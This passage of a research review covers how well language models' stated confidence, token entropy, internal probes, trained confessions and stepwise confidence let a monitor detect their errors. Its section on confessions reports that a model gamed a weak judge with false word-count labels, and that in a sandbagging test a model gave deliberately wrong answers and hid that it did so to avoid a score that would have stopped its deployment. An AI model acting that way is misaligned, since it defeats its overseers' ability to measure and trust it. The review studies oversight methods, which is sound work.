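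The study supports using AI researchers on failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues say its findings may not extend to the open-ended research that worries Bowkis and colleagues, and that new or rare failures have no benchmark to improve on. A safety assessment also has to estimate how likely such failures are.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying the harder tasks in cases where someone else knows the answer. Researchers could use questions that an expert can check but a novice supervisor cannot, or finished research projects whose results are too recent for the model to have learned.

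## Experiments: confidence in single answers

Most experiments on a model's confidence use short questions with known answers. Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, summarises the finding of "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) as reasonable calibration on questions the models had not seen in training. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) describes the finding more cautiously, saying the models could sometimes distinguish questions they answered correctly from those they did not. It adds that Xiong and colleagues (2024) found widespread overconfidence in later models, which mostly stated a confidence between 80% and 100%. When most scores fall in that range, they give a monitor little basis for sorting answers.

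### Models trained to reason

Many newer models have had extra training in writing out long reasoning before they answer. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested how this training affects stated confidence by comparing three models of the same design, each with 32 billion parameters. The first was an ordinary chat model. The second had learned from long worked solutions written by a stronger model. The third had the same training, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. The models answered 60 problems from a hard American school mathematics competition, attempting each five times, and short factual questions from SimpleQA.

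| Model | Mathematics: right | Calibration error | AUROC | Facts: right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 5.3% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Trained on worked solutions | 65.7% | 0.24 | 0.81 | 7.3% | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Also trained by reinforcement | 51.3% | 0.18 | 0.93 | 6.8% | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Calibration on mathematics improved greatly, but much of the gain could come from the models solving more problems. The chat model was right 9.7% of the time with a calibration error of 0.75, so its average stated confidence was about 85%, assuming it was overconfident throughout. A model that still stated 85% but got 65.7% right would have a calibration error of about 0.19, which is lower than the 0.24 of the model trained on worked solutions. That model's improvement over the chat model is therefore no evidence that it can better tell when it is wrong.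 The chat model's AUROC is also uncertain, because only about 29 of its 300 answers were right.

The effect of reinforcement learning is more convincing. After this training, the model solved fewer mathematics problems (accuracy fell from 65.7% to 51.3%) but was better at indicating which ones it had solved (AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93).

On factual questions, AUROC stayed at about 0.6 in all three models, but the two trained to reason abstained far less. On SimpleQA and a second set of factual questions, the chat model declined to answer 2,492 times, the model trained on worked solutions 76 times, and the one with reinforcement learning 63 times. Accuracy hardly rose, so most of the extra answers were wrong. Of two much larger DeepSeek models, the reasoning model also declined less often than the chat model (81 times against 480), but it got more of SimpleQA right (29.7% against 21.4%)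 and had a lower calibration error. Zeng and colleagues therefore warn only about small models losing awareness of what they don't know. Yona and colleagues see a more general cause. They think that training a model to persist until it has an answer favours finishing the reasoning over abstaining, so the reasoning ends up justifying a wrong answer.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models' stated confidence in wrong answers was often above 85%. Reasoning for longer made them more overconfident, most of all on the questions they got wrong.

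This need not conflict with Zeng and colleagues' finding that models state higher confidence when their reasoning is short, because the two studies compare different things. Across many questions, models probably reason briefly on the easy ones, where high confidence is often justified. Mei and colleagues instead changed how much the same model could reason about the same questions. A monitor could therefore treat unusually long reasoning as a sign of a hard question, but should not treat the confidence stated after a longer attempt as more trustworthy.

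Another experiment added a second pass that read a model's reasoning with instructions to find flaws in it. In one example, a model gave 1961, with 75% confidence, as the date of an artwork that Jasper Johns commissioned from Richard Serra. The correct year is 1969. The second pass noted that the date rested on guesses about the artists' lives and lowered the confidence to 20%. This helped because the guesses were visible in the original reasoning. More critical instructions of this kind improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made it worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

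### Why the studies disagree

In the study by Zeng and colleagues, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well on mathematics but weakly on facts. Mason and Anand got worse results when they asked four small open-weight models, "How confident are you in this answer?" The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, which means that a wrong answer usually had a higher confidence than a right one. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72, about as good as many ordinary signals, but a monitor would have to know in advance that the scores need reversing for that model and kind of question.

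The choice of questions explains part of the difference. Mason and Anand included common facts, facts that sound false (wombats produce cube-shaped droppings), questions nobody could answer, and questions about things that do not exist. Confidence was highest on plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. SimpleQA contains only questions that have an answer, so a model can get a date wrong but never has to detect that a subject is invented. Mason and Anand describe their confidence test only briefly, so it is hard to know how much their result depends on the proportion of invented subjects.

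*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) attributes part of the conflict in the literature to differences in how confidence is measured. Explicit methods ask the model how confident it is, while implicit methods infer its confidence from other evidence. Psychologists use implicit methods with animals. For example, a rat will wait longer for its food when it is more confident in its choice.

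Two tests that ask a model to state its confidence can give different results for the same model. Oliveira gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 24 questions and asked for a confidence from 1 to 10. Its confidence rose with its accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.55, though with so few questions the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.80). On a separate set of twelve facts, with a scale from 0 to 100, the model stated 100 eleven times and 95 once. By the study's count, it got eight of the twelve right, so AUROC on that set was at most 0.63, whichever answer received the 95. A supervisor who checked only answers with a confidence below 80 would have checked none of the twelve. The two sets differ in both their questions and their scales, so the study doesn't show which caused the different results. The scoring program also wrongly rejected an answer about Nobel laureates because it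 included a middle initial.

Better models seem to be better at giving their right answers more confidence than their wrong ones, but this may be only weak evidence of what a particular model knows. Some questions are hard for every model, and this is often apparent from the question itself, for instance because it contains a rare name. Evidence of self-knowledge would have to come from comparing models. When two models differ in their confidence on a question, the more confident one should be right more often. Mason and Anand found that their four models largely agreed on how uncertain they were about each question, with a correlation of 0.76. They present this as a strength because the signal does not depend on one model's quirks, but it also suggests that the signal mostly reflects the question. In a more varied group of models the correlation was 0.36, which leaves more room for differences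 between individual models.

Mathematics looks like an exception, with AUROC values above 0.9, possibly because a reasoning model can work through a problem before it states its confidence, which may then reflect how the attempt went. For example, the model can check a solution by substituting it back into the equation. It has no such check when asked where somebody was born, because it either has the fact or doesn't.

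### How often current models guess

All these experiments used models that have since been overtaken. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often current models answer wrongly instead of admitting that they don't know. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its test has 3,000 questions with open answers, each asked once. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered in part. The rate leaves out lucky guesses, because the test can't distinguish them from knowledge.

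The rates vary widely. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at its highest effort setting in September 2026, before the test's October revision. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and no loss of accuracy in the newer model. Lack of knowledge alone therefore doesn't explain why the older model guessed nine times in ten, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that common scoring rules reward guessing.

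A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the firm also publishes a net score, which ranges from −100 to 100 and is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as that description suggests, the published figures show two very different policies on when to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, 68%, and its net score of 46 implies about 22 wrong answers in every 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, which implies about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones.

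The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. With a three-point penalty, which corresponds to a 75% threshold, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate but is not among the top three on net score, so it got at most about 48% of the questions right. Either excessive caution or a smaller store of facts could explain this.

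These figures also give a rough estimate of how well a current model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon would have got 68% right if it had answered everything, matching the best accuracy of any model on the test. Then, per 100 questions, it gave 59 of its 68 right answers and withheld about 27 of its 32 wrong ones. If the confidence of right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier calculation about abstaining, its AUROC is about 0.94. If the model could have got 75% right, the estimate drops to 0.88. Both estimates are above the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues collected from studies of older models. They conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate truths from errors perfectly. That may still be right, but models seem to have come closer to it on factual recall.

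Two further details support the result. Developers could train on the published part of the test, but across 86 models, scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. When the firm launched the test in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, but the best model still scored 54.

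The test covers fields such as law, health and software, but its questions are about facts that somebody can look up. A model that has learned to decline obscure factual questions may still finish a proof whose key step it can't justify.

### Entropy of words and of meanings

A monitor with access to more than the text can measure the model's hesitation directly. At each position in an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy at position *t* is

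H_t = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the model puts its whole probability on one token, the entropy is zero. If it divides it equally among four, the entropy is 2 bits (using logarithms to base 2). With 97% on one token and 3% on another, it is about 0.19 bits. Averaging over the answer gives a single score.

Mason and Anand tested entropy on 200 questions, 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable ones designed to tempt a model into inventing something. Pooled over their four small models, entropy had an AUROC of 0.757 for separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. This does not measure how well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones, because a model can correctly decline an unanswerable question or get an answerable one wrong. On five other models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88. For these models, the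 researchers had probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position.

They then asked how much entropy would help a supervisor with limited time. Without any checks, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. The supervisor checks a fixed share of responses, starting with the most suspicious, and replaces any invention with an abstention. Each correction raises the share of acceptable responses, so the increase measures how many errors each method finds. They compared entropy with response length, because inventions tend to be wordy.

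| Share of responses checked | Errors found, checking at random | Errors found, by length | Errors found, by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 24% |
| 20% | 20% | 29% | 45% |
| 30% | 30% | 49% | 60% |

Entropy is useful here, but word count alone provides much of the same benefit. A perfect signal would find every error at the 30% level, because only 24.2% of the responses were wrong.

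The responses were hard to grade. The first automatic grader was right only 68.8% of the time, partly because it failed to recognise phrases such as "not a real syndrome" as correct responses. Its replacement, which relied partly on one of the four models under test, agreed with Mason's own grades on 75 of 80 responses.

Token entropy cannot detect a confident error because it measures only how the probabilities spread. A model that puts 99% on the wrong city has the same entropy as one that puts 99% on the right one. The problem is worse for citations. Mason and Anand found that made-up references had lower entropy than real ones, since a model can produce a plausible author and year fluently but must recall the details of an actual paper. They recommend looking citations up instead. A trained refusal such as "I don't know" also has low entropy, so the signal weakens as models learn to abstain.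 The paper is also inconsistent about the general direction of the effect. One caption describes plausible inventions as high in entropy, while another describes invented responses as lower in entropy than answers to knowable questions.

Token entropy also counts differences in wording as doubt. A model may give similar probabilities to "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" without any uncertainty about the capital. Semantic entropy avoids this problem. The monitor samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and calculates the entropy of the groups. Suppose a model is asked ten times where an obscure person was born, and four answers name Portland, three Seattle and three Denver. The semantic entropy is about 1.6 bits. If all ten name Portland in different words, it is zero.

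Farquhar and colleagues reported in 2024 that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, according to Yona and colleagues. The same review cites a top value of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, but only 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o mini on writing biographies, which depend on rare facts. Semantic entropy needs no access to the model's internals, but asking the same question repeatedly takes time and money. It misses confident errors, because the repeated answers all agree and the entropy is zero.

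Token entropy is becoming harder to measure because leading commercial reasoning models generally don't reveal their token probabilities, as Mei and colleagues point out. They also note that these probabilities can be well calibrated in a model that has only learned from text, but that later training on human feedback spoils the calibration.

### Errors that look like knowledge inside the model

To build a probe, researchers collect a set of answers, label each as right or wrong, record the model's activations for each answer, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. They hope the activations reveal a falsehood even when the model's words and probabilities do not. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024) concluded that they do, because a model's internal states differed when it was given the same question with a correct answer and with a hallucinated one.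 But the researchers supplied both answers, and the model might not react the same way to a falsehood it produces itself.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted models' own errors by cause. They turned 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database, into sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model that continues with "Chicago" is wrong, but it draws on a strong and real association, since Obama lived and worked there for years. When a model names a birthplace for Brenda Johnston, an unknown person, it has almost nothing to draw on.

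To tell the two kinds of error apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information inside the network from the person's name to the point where the model produces its answer. They then measured how far the next-token probabilities shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for right answers, the model had relied heavily on the name, and they called the error associated. Otherwise they called it unassociated. Meta's LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

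They then tested how well five signals separated right answers from each kind of error. For the probes, they trained a new classifier for each kind.

| Signal (LLaMA-3-8B) | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the representation of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
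| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All five signals worked well on unassociated errors. On associated errors, token probability was no better than chance and the best probe was weak. A second model, Mistral-7B, showed the same pattern: the last-token probe scored 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones. Methods that check whether repeated answers are consistent also did poorly on associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling an association, not whether that association is true.

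The last row of the table shows that the number of people who look up a subject on Wikipedia detects unassociated errors as well as the model's own token probabilities do, even though it contains no information about the model. Much of what looks like a model's awareness of its ignorance could therefore reflect how obscure the subject is.

The results also help explain why published AUROC values cluster where they do. Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors. When there are several kinds of error, the AUROC of a fixed score such as token probability is the average of its AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common the kind is. That gives 0.84 × 0.86 + 0.16 × 0.49 = 0.80, close to the 0.79 reported for semantic entropy. A signal can therefore have a fairly high average AUROC even if it can't detect one kind of error.

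Associated errors matter more for well-known subjects. Among the most viewed third of popularity groups, LLaMA completed 52% of the sentences correctly, made associated errors on 14% and made unassociated errors on 34%. Associated errors were therefore 29% of all errors in these groups, and if the two AUROC values hold there too, the overall AUROC would be about 0.75. Among the least viewed subjects, associated errors were only 1% of responses. A monitor who relaxes on familiar topics will therefore encounter more of the errors that no internal signal reveals. Recalling a famous theorem in too strong a form, as in the equilibrium proof, is probably one such error.

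The method is somewhat circular, because the researchers sorted the errors by one of the mechanisms they then studied. An error counts as associated only if blocking the name changes the output about as much as it does for a right answer, so it is unsurprising that attention to the name can't separate the two. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to interventions elsewhere in the network that gave similar results. They did not divide the right answers in the same way, though some of these must have relied little on the name and may have been lucky guesses. They tested only short factual completions by two small models, and did not test stated confidence or models that reason before answering.

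The difference between associated and unassociated errors also affects training. The researchers trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors, and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those where it would have made an unassociated error, but only 28% of those where it would have made an associated error. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it used to answer correctly. Training on associated errors instead taught the model to refuse only 33% of them, slightly more than the 29.5% of correct answers lost in the first training. If associated errors and correct answers have similar representations inside the network, training has no distinguishing feature to link to refusal.

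### Training a model to confess

A developer could also train a model to report its own failures. Joglekar and colleagues did this in the 2025 experiment mentioned earlier, and *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and adds later results. After answering, the model is asked for a "confession" that lists the objectives a good answer should have met, judges whether the answer met each one, and lists any uncertainties or conflicts. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and what the confession reveals doesn't change the reward for the original answer.

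The method should work because confessing honestly is easier than deceiving a second time. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick that fools the tests works 50% of the time. Training on test results will then favour the trick. Admitting the trick is easy, because the model can point to the line of code that performs it and the judge can easily check that line. As long as honest confessions convince the judge more often than denials do, training will favour honesty, even if the judge is far from perfect.

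The researchers tested this with writing tasks that prescribed the number of words in each sentence, and deliberately used a weak judge that counted badly. The model learned to exploit the judge by adding labels such as "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting such answers. Yet when the same judge rewarded confessions, their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In one example, the model confessed that the first sentence did not appear to have twelve words, despite its label. It had already noted in its reasoning that the counts might not be exact, a doubt it left out of the answer but reported in the confession.

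On tests of other kinds of misbehaviour, training mostly made confessions more definite. Before training, the model often said it was unsure whether it had misbehaved, while afterwards it more often named the objective it had failed. When the model had not misbehaved, training changed little because it was already mostly right. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, which involved deliberately poor performance. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't mention that it had done so to avoid a score that would have stopped its deployment.

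Barak and colleagues report that the method worked less well on sincere mistakes, with false confessions more likely when the original failure came from genuine confusion than when it was intentional. Their argument explains why. A model that cheated has evidence of the cheating, which makes the confession easy to write and confirm, but a model that has misremembered a birthplace has no such evidence. If it reports that it answered correctly, it is honestly reporting a wrong belief, and it can do better only by finding the right answer, which is as hard as the original task.

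The judge doesn't have the true answers either. Barak and colleagues count not needing them as an advantage, because developers can then train confessions on all their tasks instead of a special set. This works for deliberate violations, since the judge can use the confession to find them. But when the model makes a confident error, a judge without the true answer has no grounds for marking the confession down, so training doesn't push the model to notice the mistake.

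Hidden doubt lies between these cases. A model that would name a different city on half its attempts could in principle list the birthplace under uncertainties, and a judge could check this by asking the question again. The method doesn't rule this out, but the judge would have to reward confessions for matching how much the answers vary, rather than for matching evidence of a broken rule.

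## Experiments: confidence inside a chain of reasoning

Confidence in a final answer does not show where a long argument went wrong, so some developers ask models to state their confidence after every step. A program can then send the model back when its stated confidence drops, but this works only if the drop happens at a mistake.

### Stated confidence at the first wrong step

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested four open-weight models of 7 to 15 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4. The models solved school word problems and mid-level competition problems in numbered steps. After each step, the model stated its confidence in that step and in the chain.

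Theron collected 15,200 attempts, eight per problem, and kept only problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its usable attempts. If a model always fails a problem, its low confidence may reflect only how hard the problem looks. Right and wrong attempts at the same problem share its difficulty, so confidence can separate them only if it reflects what happened in each attempt.

This left 3,873 attempts, too many to mark by hand, so Theron used Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge to find the first wrong step in each. The judge received the problem, a reference solution and the attempt with its confidence figures removed. A step that followed correctly from an earlier wrong result did not count as a new error. Theron first tested the judge on 200 solutions that people had already annotated. It named the exact step in 85 of the 100 flawed solutions and found no error in 97 of the 100 sound ones. Theron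 then marked 30 of the experiment's wrong attempts without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with it on the exact step in 28. The judge was sometimes one step off, but confidence was just as flat one step before and one step after the error it named.

About half of the attempts contained an error, but the models' confidence hardly changed when they made one.

| Model | Chain confidence at the first error | Errors where it fell by 10 points or more | Right steps at the same point where it fell as much | AUROC of the step's number alone | AUROC of chain confidence, comparing steps with the same number |
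|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.69 | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 0.71 | 0.561 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.74 | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.71 | 0.500 |

At the first error, chain confidence was within half a point of step confidence in all four models, though it should fall as steps accumulate. For Qwen, multiplying the step confidences up to that point gives about 86%, but its stated chain confidence was 95%. For the other three models, the product was less than two points from the stated chain confidence, because they rated nearly every step close to 100%, which kept the product high.

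A step's number in the chain predicts whether it is off track better than any of the models' confidence figures. Theron labelled every step from the first error onwards as off track, because the error breaks the rest of the chain. If a six-step attempt goes wrong at step three, steps three to six all get the label, so late steps get it more often. A monitor that relied on the step's number would flag the last steps of every attempt, sound or flawed. Its flags would reflect the higher risk in long arguments, but they wouldn't distinguish a failed six-step attempt from a sound one.

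The same effect can make a useless confidence signal look good. A model that lowered its chain confidence by one point at every step, whether or not the step was correct, would have an AUROC of about 0.7. Theron therefore compared only steps at the same position in the chain, and the last column of the table shows the results. Any study that pools steps from different positions may be measuring mostly position.

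### Doubt from outside

Theron then tested whether the models could use doubt that they had not expressed themselves. The experiment cut off an attempt after the text of its first wrong step, wrote in both confidence figures as 95%, 50% or 10%, and let the model continue eight times. For comparison, Theron did the same with sound attempts, cut off at a similar depth after a correct step.

| Model | Right answers after a wrong step, marked 95% / 10% | Right answers after a right step, marked 95% / 10% | Precision needed to break even |
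|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% / 27.5% | 92.6% / 89.1% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% / 20.8% | 81.8% / 68.8% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% / 8.4% | 69.7% / 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% / 24.5% | 93.8% / 75.7% | 45% |

Marking a wrong step 10% instead of 95% raised later correction by 3.7 to 22.5 points. Marking a right step 10% lowered success in every model. Another version added an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever chain confidence was below 50%. Phi-4's gain on wrong steps then rose to 35 points, while Llama's loss on right steps grew to 22.8 points. With this instruction, a 10% tag led Llama to go back over its work in about 92% of continuations whether the step was right or wrong, so the tag made Llama reconsider but did not help it judge whether there was anything to correct.

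The last column gives the precision a monitor needs for its flags to help, where precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong. It follows from the gains and losses. For Llama, a flag on a wrong step gains 10.2 points and a flag on a right step loses 13.0, so flags help only if more than 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0) = 56% of them are correct. With the re-examination rule, the required precision ranged from 21% for Phi-4 to 81% for Mistral. The Phi-4 figure is uncertain because it depends on only 18 sound attempts.

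A checker's precision depends partly on how rare errors are. Suppose a checker flags 60% of wrong steps and 5% of right ones. If one step in ten is wrong, 57% of its flags are correct, which is just enough for them to help Llama. If one step in fifty is wrong, only 20% are correct, and acting on them would do harm on average in all four models under the ordinary instructions. Llama's own drops in confidence are a much worse trigger, because they occur at 8.7% of errors and 4.1% of comparable right steps. With one wrong step in ten, only 19% of the drops would occur at an error.

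Models often failed to repair an error even when told which step contained it. When Theron inserted a sentence saying that the step contained an error, the models reached the right answer in 13% (Mistral) to 43% (Phi-4) of continuations under the ordinary instructions. By Theron's counts, 42% to 61% of all attempts at these problems ended in the right answer. Starting over therefore seems better than repairing an attempt that is known to have failed, although the attempts chosen for the experiment may come from the harder problems, which would narrow the gap.

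Theron leaves open why the models' confidence stayed flat. After writing a step, a model may tend to continue as if it were sound, it may be unable to check the step, or it may have some internal sign of doubt that it does not express as a percentage. The study did not examine token probabilities or ask the models to judge their steps in a separate conversation. It also provides little evidence about larger models or models trained to backtrack. The judge relied on reference solutions, which nobody has for an open question.

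### Errors in the model's own words

Earlier work gave some evidence that models continue from mistakes they could recognise. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false claim. When asked separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%.

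In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is 1 minus the ratio of the success rate with the error in the model's own text to the success rate with the error in the user's message. If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of the same errors in its own text, the blind spot is 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%.

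Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In common training sets for ordinary chat models, the typical example contains no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two sets of long worked reasoning, the typical example contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training a model on 5,306 examples of correction reduced its blind spot by 76%.

This is encouraging, but the errors were planted. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these to the models as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Zhang and colleagues' much higher figures come from questions designed to produce mistakes that the models could recognise. Models also know enough to correct a slip in simple addition. When a model makes a mistake unprompted, a gap in its knowledge may both cause the mistake and keep the model from noticing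 it.

### Models trained to backtrack

Reasoning models often write "wait" and try again, so they might do better. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning of four such models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Three of them, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, rarely corrected the error in their reasoning. But on school word problems, when their reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, they still gave the right final answer 55% to 78% of the time. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected the error in 43% of word problems and 82% of competition problems. A monitor who read only the reasoning of the first three models would have rejected many correct answers.

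The models rarely recovered when the errors were their own. Phan and colleagues report a recovery rate of at most 1.9%, but that is a share of all questions, most of which the models got right. Among questions where the reasoning ended in a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right 0% to 11% of the time. This figure excludes mistakes that the models corrected while still reasoning, so it measures only how they handle the errors that survive. A supervisor who tested a model's self-correction by planting errors would still greatly overestimate it, which is another case of Collins's problem with substitute signals.

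Other tests on newer systems give mixed results. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models openly fixed a planted error in 27% of cases as they continued. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measures how often models reach the right answer after at least one detected failure. Reasoning models recovered this way two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that need step-by-step computation, but less often on LogiQA2, a logic test. *SecondChance* (2026) tested whether twelve models, acting as agents with software tools, could undo their own errors. On two of its benchmarks, the best model completed 54% of the recoveries when it had a plan to follow, and nine of the twelve models corrected nothing without a plan. These figures include errors that were impossible to fix.

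Words of doubt in the reasoning are a poor guide to whether a model will change its answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Whenever a model proposed an answer, they asked for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. About 87% of attempts contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed an answer about eight times on average before stopping. A word such as "Wait" or "Hmm" followed at least half of the proposals before the last one. Stated confidence correlated only weakly with whether the model then stopped (0.15, where the highest possible value was 0.59).

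The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that differed between high and low stated confidence. Strengthening this pattern partway through the reasoning cut about four proposals and 1,300 tokens from an average attempt with little loss of accuracy, so most of the rechecking had added little. Eight confirmations of an answer are not eight independent pieces of evidence, because each one follows from the same text.

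Hedges on individual steps have a similar weakness. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisively models worded each step with three estimates of their internal confidence. The step-by-step rank correlations were 0.45 for an estimate from token probabilities, 0.21 for one that also used the model's internal states, and 0.16 for agreement between resampled steps. Training a Llama model on long reasoning made its wording much less decisive on graduate-level science questions (from 0.80 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1), while the estimate from internal states rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. The model had learned a more cautious style from its training examples without becoming less confident inside, so a monitor would be wrong to take its hedges as signs of doubt.

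### How reasoning changes confidence in the answer

Reasoning before answering can also spoil confidence signals that work well without it. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested models that answer questions about images. They measured how well each signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B was right more often than the ordinary version (80% against 64%). But the score for token entropy fell from 0.41 in the ordinary version to −0.06 in the reasoning version, while the score for agreement among ten sampled answers rose from 0.35 to 0.77.

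Their explanation is that the answer is already implicit in the reasoning. Once the reasoning has reached "3 inches", the tokens of "3 inches" are highly probable whether or not the object is 3 inches long. The probability then measures consistency with the model's own text. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length was not the cause. The number of times the answer appeared in the reasoning mattered more, and even wrong answers had higher probabilities when they were mentioned more often.

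Welch and colleagues tested this by masking every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recalculating the probability of the same answer. On general-knowledge questions about images, the probability's ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without any reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The MathVista result was harder to interpret because masking random tokens did a lot of damage by itself.

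Text models may well behave the same way, though this study did not test them. If so, each restatement that Cheng and colleagues counted could raise the answer's probability without adding evidence. Agreement between separate samples avoids this problem because the model generates each sample independently.

Models can also be overconfident that they have found every answer. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to list every valid timetable under a set of constraints, or every subset of some numbers that adds up to a given total, and then to state their confidence in the list. The researchers used a program to find every solution, then compared each model's confidence with the share of solutions it had found. Without long reasoning, the average gap between the two was above 78 points for every model. With long reasoning, it fell to single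 digits for OpenAI's o4-mini but stayed above 56 points for the open-weight models.

In the timetabling task, Qwen3-8B found only 10% of the solutions even with long reasoning. Combining the lists from 32 attempts raised this to 50%, but the gap between confidence and completeness was still 64 points. The same error matters in a proof by cases, which must cover every case, and in a safety assessment, which needs a list of the ways a system could fail. Checking the items on such a list does not show whether any are missing.

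### Comparing steps and carrying confidence forward

If a model cannot judge its steps while writing them, a monitor could ask it about each step afterwards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, found that this hardly helps. They tested three models, two of them reasoning models, on three sets of questions. The probability a model gave to its own step being true had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

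They did better by sampling 20 solutions to the same problem and comparing them. A step scores high if it matches steps in solutions that reached the right answer, so two solutions that calculate the same intermediate costs in a different order can both score well. The best version, a small trained network that compares the structure of the solutions, had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.81. Showing a model these step scores along with its wrong solution raised its correction rate by up to 13.5% compared with telling it only that the answer was wrong.

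The method requires labels for which solutions are correct. In place of an answer key, Liu and colleagues used the majority answer. For Phi-4-reasoning, the majority answer matched the key about 80% of the time, and the AUROC stayed at 0.66 on questions that need several facts. For Llama-3.1-8B, it matched about 28% of the time, and the AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.57. The method therefore weakens on the questions that most models get wrong, where a supervisor needs it most.

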